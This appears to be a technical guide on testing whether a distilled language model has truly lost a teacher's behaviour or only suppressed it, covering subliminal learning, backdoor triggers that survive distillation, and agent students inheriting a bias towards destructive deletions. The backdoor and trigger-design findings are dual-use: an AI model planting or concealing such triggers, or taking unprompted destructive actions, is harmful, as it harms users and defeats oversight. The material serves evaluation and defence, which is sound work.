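# Testing whether a distilled model has lost a behaviour or only stopped showing it

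## What distillation passes on, and what it means for a behaviour to be lost

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers of language models use it mainly to get a smaller, cheaper model that behaves much like a large one. DeepSeek distilled the reasoning of its R1 model into smaller Qwen and Llama models, and the developers of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 also use distillation to improve their smaller models (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, 2026).

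The student never imitates the teacher completely. Some of the loss is accidental, and some may be intended. For example, a developer may want a student with the teacher's general ability but without its knowledge of dangerous biology. In either case, someone may notice that one of the teacher's behaviours (the target behaviour) no longer appears in the student's outputs, and need to know whether the student has lost it or only stopped showing it.

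### The two forms of distillation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities for which token comes next.

In sequence distillation, which Kim and Rush introduced in 2016, the developer samples text from the teacher and trains the student on it as on any other text. The developer needs only the teacher's written answers. *StatLLaMA* (2026), a paper on a language model for statistics, used this method through the teacher's online interface and notes that closed commercial models often give no access to their logits.

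Logit distillation goes back to Hinton, Vinyals and Dean in 2015. Here the student has to match the teacher's probabilities over all possible next tokens. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Yang (2024), in *Survey on Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, writes as a sum over the options:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student)

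Suppose the text so far is "The founding year of the World Health Organization is", and only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Contribution (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.50) = 0.2355 |
| 1949 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.30) = −0.0811 |
| 1950 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.20) = −0.0693 |

The contributions add up to 0.085. If the student matched the teacher exactly, every ratio would be 1, so every logarithm and the total would be 0. In training, the developer averages the divergence over all positions in the text, as in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026), and adjusts the student's weights (its numerical parameters) to reduce the average.

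Each term of the divergence is multiplied by the teacher's probability, so rare tokens contribute little to the total. If the teacher gives a token probability 0.001 and the student gives it 0.0001, with everything else in proportion, the student is only a tenth as likely to produce that token. Yet the divergence is 0.0014, about a sixtieth of the figure above. A low average divergence is therefore weak evidence that the student has kept the teacher's rare behaviours.

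Sequence distillation and logit distillation aim at the same result. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that cross-entropy, the loss in ordinary text training, equals the KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the teacher. With unlimited teacher text, sequence distillation would therefore train the student towards the same result as logit distillation. But real datasets are finite, and a token with a probability of 0.001 appears only about once in a thousand draws, while logit distillation supplies that probability every time the context occurs.

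Whether a student learns from its teacher's sampled answers or from its probabilities can strongly affect whether it inherits a behaviour. Mansurov and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher to refuse requests that contained a trigger, then distilled it into students without showing them any examples of the triggered refusal. Of two students the same size as the teacher, the one that learned from sampled answers refused 3.0% of triggered prompts, while the one that learned from probabilities on the same instructions refused 69.0%.

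Neither form determines everything about the student. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, describes distillation as a lossy projection, in which training constrains the outputs the developer chose to match, on the inputs they chose to use, and leaves the rest free. Wang worries that students lose useful abilities without anyone noticing, and cites work on distilled code models in which accuracy scores missed behavioural discrepancies of up to 62%. Unwanted behaviours that training doesn't constrain may also be lost, but they may persist because nothing in the training specifically removes them.

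### Where the student starts

The student's starting weights matter as much as the form of training. A student that starts from random weights has no behaviours, so anything it can do afterwards came from the distillation data. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained students of this kind in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, with 100 million parameters in their language experiments.

More often the student is a smaller model that has already gone through pretraining, the first phase of training on a large body of general text, such as the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 student in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments. Such a student may have learned the target behaviour from that text, not from the teacher.

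The student can also start from the teacher's base model, the pretrained model from which the developer made the teacher, so that teacher and student share an initialisation. If the base model already had the target behaviour, the student has it before distillation begins.

A last possibility is a damaged copy of the teacher. The developer may prune the teacher, which means deleting part of its weights, and use distillation to recover the lost accuracy; *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* works this way. Or the developer may add noise. Lee and colleagues first suppressed a behaviour in a model, then built the student by mixing that model's weights with random numbers:

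student weights = (1 − α) × teacher weights + α × β × noise

Here α sets how far the copy moves from the original, and β sets the strength of the noise. At α = 0 the copy is unchanged, and when both equal 1 the student starts from ordinary random weights. An α between 0 and 1 leaves some of the teacher's weights in place, and possibly some of what they encode. Lee and colleagues found that students with almost the same outputs could relearn a behaviour at very different speeds, depending on their starting point.

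### Suppressed and absent

If outputs are a poor guide, "lost" has to be defined by something else. Researchers in machine unlearning, who try to remove data or abilities from a finished model, have argued about this for years, mostly over models that were not distilled. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that many evaluations count a model as having forgotten something when it only fails to give the reference answer. A model that refuses every question would pass such a test. They would reserve "unlearning" for models that are approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without the data.

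Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer a stricter criterion for single facts. A fact has been removed if the mutual information between the final weights and the fact is zero. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the training text had changed to match, the weights after a successful removal should not differ in any predictable way. Checking this directly would mean retraining the model under many versions of history, so Deeb and Roger approximate the check by trying to recover the fact.

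A tester can measure the effort needed to produce the target behaviour in the student and compare it with the effort needed in a never-trained baseline, a comparable model whose training never included that behaviour. The behaviour is suppressed if the student does not show it in ordinary use but a tester can bring it back with clearly less effort than the baseline needs to learn it. It is absent if, within a stated test budget, it is no easier to bring out or teach in the student than in the baseline.

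The baseline is necessary because fine-tuning, or brief further training, can teach almost any model almost anything. Suppose a student reaches 80% accuracy on the target after 40 steps of fine-tuning. That result alone doesn't show whether the steps uncovered the behaviour or taught it afresh, an objection Deeb and Roger raise about relearning speed in general. If the baseline needs 400 steps to reach the same accuracy, the student had a large head start, but if it also needs 40, the student had none. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the Anamnesis Index, which is based on this comparison. Values near 1 indicate removal, and values far below 1 indicate that information remains.

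Effort can also be measured in units other than steps. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) expresses a model's remaining biology performance as the share of the original training compute that an ordinary model would need to match it, and found less than 5% for every removal method it compared. Whatever the unit, slow relearning does not always show that a behaviour is lost, because some methods deliberately make fine-tuning slower without removing anything.

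A claim that a behaviour is absent must state how extensive the search for it was, because a failed search rules out only what it tried. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, without distillation, on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. The team still calls its attacks a lower bound on the worst case and acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. The result should therefore be reported as "absent up to 10,000 steps on this data with these settings", since attacks with a larger budget could still succeed.

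A model can also answer questions using information its weights lack, if the prompt supplies it. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues answered biology questions well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A test that supplies the missing information therefore measures reading comprehension rather than knowledge stored in the weights.

### Knowledge, capability and disposition

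The test depends on what has gone missing. The founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948, is a piece of knowledge. Nobody can work it out from general principles or from the dates of unrelated events. If a student model recovers it after fine-tuning only on such dates, the information was already in the model.

Multiplication is a capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Capabilities generalise from one example to another, so a few worked multiplications may teach the student to do others. The method of using unrelated dates therefore fails here, and the tester has to rely on comparing the student's learning speed with the baseline's. A narrow test can also miss a capability. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that learned from unauthorised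 mathematical reasoning and no longer answers the particular questions in that data, but may still have the general skill the data helped to build.

A disposition is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) calls this propensity. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), for example, students distilled from an unsafe teacher shifted towards destructive actions when their instructions were ambiguous, even though the researchers had filtered the training data. The students still largely obeyed explicit prohibitions, so a tester who tried only those would probably have missed the shift.

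Getting a model to do something when asked is weak evidence of a disposition, since most competent models can, for example, delete files when told to. The better evidence is how often the student deletes files unprompted, compared with the baseline under the same conditions. Relearning tests may also be much less informative for dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering harmful text from training data did not consistently protect models against fine-tuning towards harmful compliance, and they speculate that tendencies, unlike scientific facts, need no precise knowledge. If so, a baseline that was never trained to have the disposition may acquire it almost as fast as a student that had it all along.

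### Four states behind a silent output

If a tester gives a student a few hundred ordinary prompts and the target behaviour never appears, the behaviour may be absent. It may also be suppressed, with the weights still holding most of what is needed to produce it, or it may depend on a condition the tester has not tried, such as a trigger phrase.

The student may instead have learned the behaviour too weakly for it to show, which is a particular hazard with small models. In the refusal experiment of Mansurov and colleagues, the 0.6-billion-parameter student refused 19.0% of triggered prompts after logit distillation, against 69.0% for the 1.7-billion-parameter student. The weaker behaviour was still easy to see there, but a behaviour can be much rarer. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small models, none of them distilled,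 that scored zero on tasks under ordinary testing. They kept sampling answers until one or two passed, rather than drawing a fixed number, and estimated the success rate as passes divided by attempts. Some of the rates were around one in 100,000.

At that rate, a hundred attempts have a 0.1% chance of producing at least one success, and a tester would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance. The method also requires a task on which blind guessing scores nothing. On a four-option multiple-choice question, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, which would hide the rare real successes.

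The four states partly overlap. A weakly learned behaviour may well come back faster than the baseline can learn it, in which case it also meets the definition of suppressed. The difference between weakly learned and suppressed hardly matters when deciding whether to release the model, since a little fine-tuning could restore the behaviour in either case. It matters more to a developer who wants to know what went wrong, because a weak behaviour may become visible in the next, larger student.

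To tell these states apart, the tester first checks the training record for how the behaviour could have reached the student, including the data, the form of distillation and the starting weights. The tester then chooses the comparison models needed to interpret every later result. These include the never-trained baseline and a positive control, a model known to hold the behaviour in suppressed form, which shows whether the tests can detect suppression. The next step is elicitation, which means trying to draw the behaviour out through prompts and other inputs without changing the weights. It comes early because one clear success rules out absence. If it fails, the tester fine-tunes the student and the baseline side by side in a relearning test, then examines the student with probes, small classifiers that read properties from a model's internal activations. The tester has enough evidence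 for a verdict only after these steps, and reports it with the testing budget.

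## Tracing how the behaviour could have reached the student

Before running any test, the tester should work out which of four ways the target behaviour could have reached the student. The student may have inherited it in its starting weights. The distillation data may contain visible demonstrations of it. The teacher's sampled outputs may carry it as a statistical signal that a reader would not detect. Or the student may have learned it from the teacher's full output probabilities.

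Which tests are worth running depends on which routes remain open. For example, if the developer used logit distillation and the teacher may contain a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger), a thousand ordinary prompts would reveal very little. The tester should spend the time trying possible triggers instead.

### Inherited weights and visible demonstrations

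To check for inheritance, the tester runs the test for the target behaviour on the checkpoint (the saved weights) from which distillation began. Even a weak result matters, because distillation can strengthen a behaviour the checkpoint already has. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) started from a Qwen model that counted letters correctly 27.3% of the time. They trained a teacher to count well, had it answer unrelated instructions, removed anything about counting or spelling, and trained a copy of the original model on the remaining answers. This student counted correctly 44.1% of the time, or 59.8% when the team trained only the attention layers of the teacher and student. A control student, trained on the original model's own answers to the same prompts, scored 26.6%.

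If the student began as a pruned or noised copy of the teacher, that copy may score zero on tests for the behaviour and still hold much of it, so the tester also has to run a relearning test on it. A student that began with random weights could not have inherited the behaviour this way.

The tester searches the distillation data for visible demonstrations of the behaviour. Keyword searches miss some of these. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, a filter with 25 word patterns missed a call to a tool named purge_records, which the team found only when a second language model read the data. A demonstration in the data shows that the behaviour could have reached the student this way, but if the search finds none, the two less visible routes remain possible.

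### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the main experiment. A teacher model with a system prompt (a standing instruction) to love owls generated sequences of numbers. The team filtered out anything that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a clean copy of the same model on the remaining numbers. This student came to prefer owls too. The effect also appeared when the teacher produced code or written-out reasoning.

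The preference passed between models with the same base, but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason. When two networks start from the same weights, a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also tends, under suitable conditions, to move the student's weights in the teacher's direction, whatever the text is about.

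The size of the effect depends on how strongly the teacher has the trait. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened a teacher's refusals by degrees, had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained students from the same base on the answers. They then measured how often each model complied with 100 harmful prompts and calculated:

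transfer ratio = (student − control student) / (weakened teacher − original teacher)

For Qwen2.5 at the strongest setting, the weakened teacher complied with 92% of the harmful prompts and the original with 4%, while the student complied with 60% and the control student with 6%. The student's increase over its control was therefore 54 points, or 0.61 of the teacher's 88-point increase over the original. Transfer in Llama-2 was closer to a threshold. When the teacher complied with 45% of the prompts, its student complied with 5%, and the student reached 25% only when the teacher reached 94%. Each setting had a single student, so the exact threshold is uncertain. Still, a tester cannot conclude that a teacher with a strong trait is safe just because a milder version of the trait failed to transfer.

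### Subliminal learning as a steering vector

How can numbers carry a love of owls? Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in some direction when added to its internal activations. They calculated one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

teacher vector = average activations with "You love cats" − average activations with a neutral prompt

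student vector = average activations after fine-tuning − average activations before

During training, the student's vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's. For students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the alignment stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction.

The interventions are better evidence than the alignment. When the team removed the teacher vector during number generation, nearly all of the transfer disappeared, even with the system prompt still in place. When they replaced the system prompt with the vector, the student acquired the preference from the numbers. Undoing the student's shift along its own vector removed more than half of what it had acquired.

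On this account, the vector makes the model talk more about cats and also has incidental effects on unrelated outputs, such as which numbers it picks. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the incidental effects. A student with the same weights can reproduce those effects by learning the vector, and it then picks up the preference for cats too. In a different model, the same preference would have different incidental effects, so training on the numbers would pass on little of it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this dependence on the student's weights differently, by treating the number-generating teacher as essentially a random network. Only a student that started out very similar to the teacher could then learn the same bias from the number patterns.

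The steering account also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals, and the four whose vectors never shifted the original model's preferences did not transfer. A tester with access to the weights could therefore use steerability as a quick screen. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that steerability no longer predicted transfer once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's own preference, which is even quicker to measure.

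A single steering vector does not explain everything that passes from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to compute a function that turns four integers into four others. They defined the function with a small random neural network, so it could not have been in any model's pretraining data. They then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities over unrelated text from which they had removed all digits. The student explained 38% of the variance in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. A steering vector optimised directly on the task explained 39%. When the team shifted every input by a half, the vector fell to 11% but the student fell only to 29%, so the student had learned something more general than the vector. A student trained on sampled text instead of probabilities learned to answer with four integers but explained none of the variance.

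### How much a different starting point protects

If subliminal learning needed a shared initialisation, a developer could prevent it by choosing a student from another model family. Tang and colleagues tested whether it does, using small models whose pretraining differed in controlled ways. They tried to pass on animal preferences through number sequences under many training settings, and counted how often a student showed a stronger preference than every matched control.

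| Teacher and student | Runs where the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initialisation and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

So a different starting point usually makes the transfer much weaker without preventing it. The largest rise between models with different initialisations and data orders was 61.1 points. The team also obtained transfer while training all the weights with plain gradient descent. Blank and colleagues had failed to do so in larger models and concluded that the effect needs an adaptive optimiser (one that scales each weight's updates separately). Because the two groups disagree, a tester should not use the training method to rule out subliminal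 learning.

These experiments used numbers, and ordinary language can carry more. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a Qwen3 teacher, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and one less willing. Both answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. They trained students from other base models on these answers, then tested the students on workplace scenarios in which reaching the goal risked harming someone. Granite students avoided the harm in 51.5% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher and 28.1% after learning from the other, while Qwen2.5 students avoided it in 58.7% and 31.0%. Transfer from a second teacher family, Mistral, was weaker and less consistent.

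Much of this signal was at divergence tokens, positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. These made up only about 2% of the text and were often ordinary words such as "how" and "rather", in answers that a reviewer would see as correct solutions to science problems. When Tang and Yen left these tokens out of training, the gap between the two students shrank by 64% for Granite and 28% for Qwen2.5, compared with leaving out the same number of random positions.

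A hidden signal may also give the student a behaviour similar to the target one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colour preferences and found strong transfer within clusters of similar traits. A tester who asks only about the teacher's exact trait could miss a shift towards similar ones.

### Unsafe actions from filtered agent data

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* produced the shift towards destructive actions mentioned in the previous section by first training a Llama teacher on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right answer. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, and a filter discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything like it. A student from the same base model was trained on the remaining plans.

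On 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account that had broken the terms of service, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. But three repetitions with different random seeds gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Testing only the 8.8% run would have made the problem look much milder.

Part of the 34.3 points came from the teacher's planning style rather than its bias towards deletion. The teacher's plans were short and committed to an action immediately, and students copied that style. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained a control teacher on the same tasks in the same format, but replaced each destructive action with a reversible one. The control teacher's student still chose the destructive action 6.9% of the time. In a second setting, where the agents could look things up before acting and their actions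 took effect, the deletion teacher's student began with a destructive action in 24.9% of episodes, compared with 4.9% for the control teacher's student. This 20.0-point gap is the better estimate of what the student inherited from the teacher's bias towards deletion.

The researchers could not find what carried the behaviour to the student. The plans that passed the filter were, if anything, milder than the control teacher's, so a student that copied the visible choices should have become more cautious. The filter may have contributed, because it removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans in the three repetitions, and the selection of prompts that remained could itself carry information. This can't be the whole explanation, since the behaviour still transferred in larger models for which the filter kept most of the data. A developer should still keep the discarded examples so that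 a tester can see what the filter selected for.

### Two properties, four channels

The refusal rates quoted in the previous section come from a larger experiment by Mansurov and colleagues, the most direct comparison of routes so far. They gave each teacher either knowledge of a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) or the backdoor already described, a triggered refusal. They then distilled each teacher in four ways. The data were either number sequences or answers to prompts from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, and the student trained on either the teacher's sampled text or its probabilities. Each distillation set had 3,000 examples. Besides the Qwen3 models, they tested a Gemma 4B teacher with 4B and 2B students.

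For the backdoor they tried four triggers: the invented word "BadMagic", two arbitrary five-digit numbers, and a combination of the common words "name", "difference" and "many" scattered through the prompt. The teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of triggered prompts. The table gives the students' refusal rates for the common-word trigger. A language-model judge scored these after exact matching had missed every student's refusals.

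| Student | Before distillation | Numbers, sampled | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, sampled | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 4B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Across all four triggers, no student trained on sampled text refused more than 5.5% of triggered prompts. These students refused 1.7% on average, slightly less than the 2.2% refused by the undistilled models. Mansurov and colleagues conclude that sampled outputs did not transmit the backdoor in their setup.

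Their explanation is that the teacher behaves normally when the backdoor's trigger is absent, so its sampled answers contain little of the backdoor behaviour for the student to learn. The agent researchers saw something similar when they trained a teacher to delete things only after a trigger phrase. Its students inherited none of the policy, though the teacher had learned it rather weakly.

The amount of data also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Qwen teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, then distilled it on number sequences with no names and no French. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities on about 90,000 sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names (15.0% to 38.8% across three runs) and 0.0% of prompts with male names. When students learned only from sampled numbers, with a teacher made differently, the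 team needed 4.5 million sequences. These students first answered female names in French after about 3.4 million training examples, and the rate peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. Mansurov and colleagues used 3,000 samples. Their null result therefore holds for small distillation sets, and a developer who distils on millions of samples should not rely on it.

The results for benchmark knowledge were different. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, students improved on average in all four channels, by 3.2 points with sampled numbers, 1.9 with number probabilities, and 4.8 with either form of Dolly. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the average gains were 1.9 to 3.2 points. Nearly all of the ARC-Challenge gains came from the Qwen students, since the Gemma 4B student already scored 89% before distillation.

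To see how much of this came from distillation in general, the researchers repeated all four channels for the smaller Qwen student with a teacher that had never trained on the benchmark.

| Benchmark and channel | Before distillation | Clean teacher | Benchmark-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, numbers, sampled | 26.3% | 28.3% | 29.8% |
| GPQA, numbers, probabilities | 26.3% | 28.3% | 29.3% |
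| GPQA, Dolly, sampled | 26.3% | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| GPQA, Dolly, probabilities | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.8% |
| ARC, numbers, sampled | 50.0% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| ARC, numbers, probabilities | 50.0% | 52.0% | 55.5% |
| ARC, Dolly, sampled | 50.0% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| ARC, Dolly, probabilities | 50.0% | 49.0% | 56.7% |

The GPQA evidence for number sequences is thin. The test has only 198 four-option questions, the student began close to guessing, and the benchmark-trained teacher's advantage over the clean one amounts to two or three questions. The ARC differences are much larger, at 3.5 to 8.9 points, but they may not reflect knowledge of science. The benchmark teachers had trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and the clean teacher had not, so their students might only have picked up a better way of answering such questions. A control teacher trained on unrelated multiple-choice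 questions would settle this, much as the format-matched control did in the agent study.

Most of these results also come from a single training seed. Given the spread in the agent study, a difference of a few points between two single runs deserves little weight. The difference between 1.5% and 85.5% is much harder to attribute to chance, especially because logit distillation on Dolly beat sampling for every student and every trigger.

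### Why triggers made of common words survive

Mansurov and colleagues took their common-word trigger from *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025), which began by testing six existing backdoors, mostly with rare triggers. Each backdoor made a Llama 2 teacher comply with harmful requests. After logit distillation on Alpaca, another public instruction dataset, no student complied with more than 5.7% of triggered requests, even where the teacher had complied with 93.3%. The attackers had picked rare tokens to keep the backdoors hidden in normal use, so the tokens appeared in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions and the distillation data almost never activated the backdoors.

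De Muri and colleagues then built triggers from several tokens that are common individually but rarely occur together. For example, a teacher might be trained to refuse when "name", "difference" and "many" all appear. A prompt with only "many" gets a normal answer, so nobody reading the teacher's output sees anything wrong, but the word still slightly raises the teacher's probability of refusing. In logit distillation, the student is trained to match that increase every time one of the three words appears, which is often. It learns a small association between each word and refusal, and when all three words appear together, the associations add up and the student refuses.

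The researchers checked this by removing every Alpaca example that contained any of the trigger tokens and then putting the examples back gradually. The backdoor transferred more strongly as they restored more examples. Most of the effect came from examples with exactly one of the tokens.

This also explains why reading the text is a poor check on logit distillation. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text, screened it for animal words, and used the teacher only to supply probabilities. The students still picked up the teacher's preference for a particular animal. Words related to that animal appeared among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as among the original model's, although none of those words appeared in the training text. Removing the animal names from the calculation sharply reduced the transfer but did not eliminate it.

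Backdoors of this kind can cross model families, but to tell whether one has, a tester always needs the rate of the behaviour both with and without the trigger. When the trigger switched the answer to French, a Mistral student of a Llama 2 teacher answered in French on 68.6% of triggered prompts and 3.3% of others. When the trigger was for harmful compliance, the same pairing complied on 20.7% of prompts with the trigger and 21.1% without it, so the student had not learned the trigger but had lost some of its safety training in general.

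Rare triggers can also carry over to the student. In the Gemma 4B student of Mansurov and colleagues, logit distillation on Dolly transferred "BadMagic" and the two numeric triggers at rates of 41.5% to 46.0%, which the frequency explanation does not predict. Some students gave refusals that described the trigger as a typo or invalid input. These students may have learned to refuse out-of-place words in general, and trying other odd words in the same prompts would test this.

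### Matching the tests to the route

The table summarises these findings. "Same base" means that the teacher and student share an initialisation. If more than one row applies to a student, the tester needs to run the tests for each of those rows.

| Starting weights | Channel | Type of behaviour | Likely route | Test it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model that already shows the behaviour | Either | Any | Inherited weights | Measure the starting checkpoint, then compare relearning speed with a never-trained baseline |
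| Pruned or noised copy of the teacher | Either | Knowledge or capability | Inherited weights | Relearning test, even if the checkpoint scores zero |
| Random | Sampled text | Knowledge or capability | Demonstrations that the filter missed | Search the data by meaning as well as by keyword, then a relearning test |
| Same base | Sampled text, apparently unrelated | Disposition | Hidden signal | Many ambiguous tasks, several training seeds, and a control student from a format-matched teacher |
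| Different family | Sampled answers in ordinary language | Disposition | Hidden signal in the wording | The same, including neighbouring traits |
| Same base | Probabilities | New capability | Teacher's probabilities | Direct test on fresh problems, then a relearning test |
| Any | Probabilities | Triggered behaviour | Teacher's probabilities | Trigger search that includes combinations of common words, with and without the trigger |
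| Same base | Sampled text, millions of examples | Triggered behaviour | Hidden signal, probably weak | Trigger search with enough samples to detect a low rate |

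## Choosing the models to compare the student with

The tester has to run every test on other models as well as on the student. Fine-tuning or a prompt can produce many behaviours in almost any capable model, so the important result is the difference between the student and a model that never had the target behaviour.

An experiment with image classifiers, none of them distilled, shows why it helps to include a model that never saw the relevant data. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used various unlearning methods to make classifiers forget a set of unusual aeroplane pictures. Accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%. The team then fine-tuned the classifiers on only the remaining training images, and for many of the methods accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without the pictures stayed at 50%,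 so the unlearned classifiers must have kept information about them. Without that comparison, the rise might have meant only that further training had made the classifiers better at recognising aeroplanes.

The retrained classifier had never seen the pictures and still got half of them right, so a score of 50% is no sign of remaining knowledge. The unlearned and retrained classifiers behaved alike on typical aeroplane pictures, presumably because any competent classifier can recognise those. A tester should therefore choose questions that a model can't answer from general ability.

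### Three possible baselines

The most thorough baseline is a model of the student's size and design, trained from scratch on data that contains nothing related to the behaviour. If the student relearns the behaviour much faster than this model learns it, the student probably already had some of it, whatever the source.

A second option is to repeat the distillation with a clean teacher, a version of the teacher without the behaviour. This controls for the side effects of distillation, which can change scores by themselves. Mansurov and colleagues used a clean-teacher control.

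The clean teacher's student counts as never-trained only if its starting weights lacked the behaviour, and a pretrained checkpoint may already have it. Suppose the checkpoint had learned some dangerous biology and both students still have it in suppressed form. They would relearn it at the same speed, and the tester would wrongly conclude that neither had it. In this case the comparison shows only whether the teacher passed the behaviour on.

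Comparing the student with the checkpoint it started from takes the least compute. This comparison has the same problem with inherited behaviours, and it can't separate the teacher's influence from the other effects of further training. If the student started from random weights, the checkpoint is an untrained network and no use as a baseline.

| Baseline | What the comparison isolates | Cost | Availability | Typical flaw |
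|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained from scratch on filtered data | Anything the student holds, from any source | A full pretraining run | A few public models | The filter misses relevant text |
| Student of a clean teacher, same recipe | What this teacher passed on | A clean teacher and another distillation run | Usually only to the developer | The teachers also differ in format or style |
| Starting checkpoint | What changed during distillation | Testing only | Good if the base model is public | Side effects of training look like the teacher's influence |

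A student distilled from a clean teacher is usually the better comparison when testing for a disposition, because filtering pretraining data does not reliably prevent dispositions. For knowledge, the tester should try to obtain a model pretrained on filtered data.

### The Deep Ignorance models

Few testers have the compute to pretrain a baseline. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that training one of their 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. They have released the Deep Ignorance suite of 18 models, which includes unfiltered and filtered versions with the same architecture.

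To build the filter, the team had a language model extract technical terms from papers on biology relevant to biological threats, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strong filter deleted all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining set. The weak filter passed them to a classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, and the team replaced the deleted text by going through the filtered data slightly more than once.

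The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

| Model | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
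|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Strong filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |

Random guessing scores 25%. The strongly filtered model scores at that level when it rates each answer separately, but about ten points higher on multiple choice. The extra points may come from guessing strategies, relevant text that passed the filter, or both. A student that scored 35% on multiple choice would therefore seem to know something when compared with chance, even though it did no better than the filtered models.

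These models are unsuitable as a direct baseline for most students. They have had no instruction tuning, they have lower general ability than other open models of their size, and they differ in too many ways from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 student. But a developer could start one student from the filtered model and another from the unfiltered model, then distil both in the same way. For smaller students, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) provides code for training models of 113 million to about 1 billion parameters on data with most medical text removed.

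### Positive controls

If the student and the baseline both score zero, the behaviour may be absent, or the test may be unable to detect it. The tester needs a positive control to tell which.

The teacher is the easiest comparison model to obtain. If the test can't find the behaviour there, the questions or the scoring are at fault. But the teacher shows the behaviour openly, so finding it there doesn't establish that the test would detect suppression. Scoring problems can also go unnoticed on the teacher. Mansurov and colleagues trained their backdoored teachers to refuse in one fixed sentence. A scorer that looked only for that sentence would work on such a teacher but miss a student that refused in other words.

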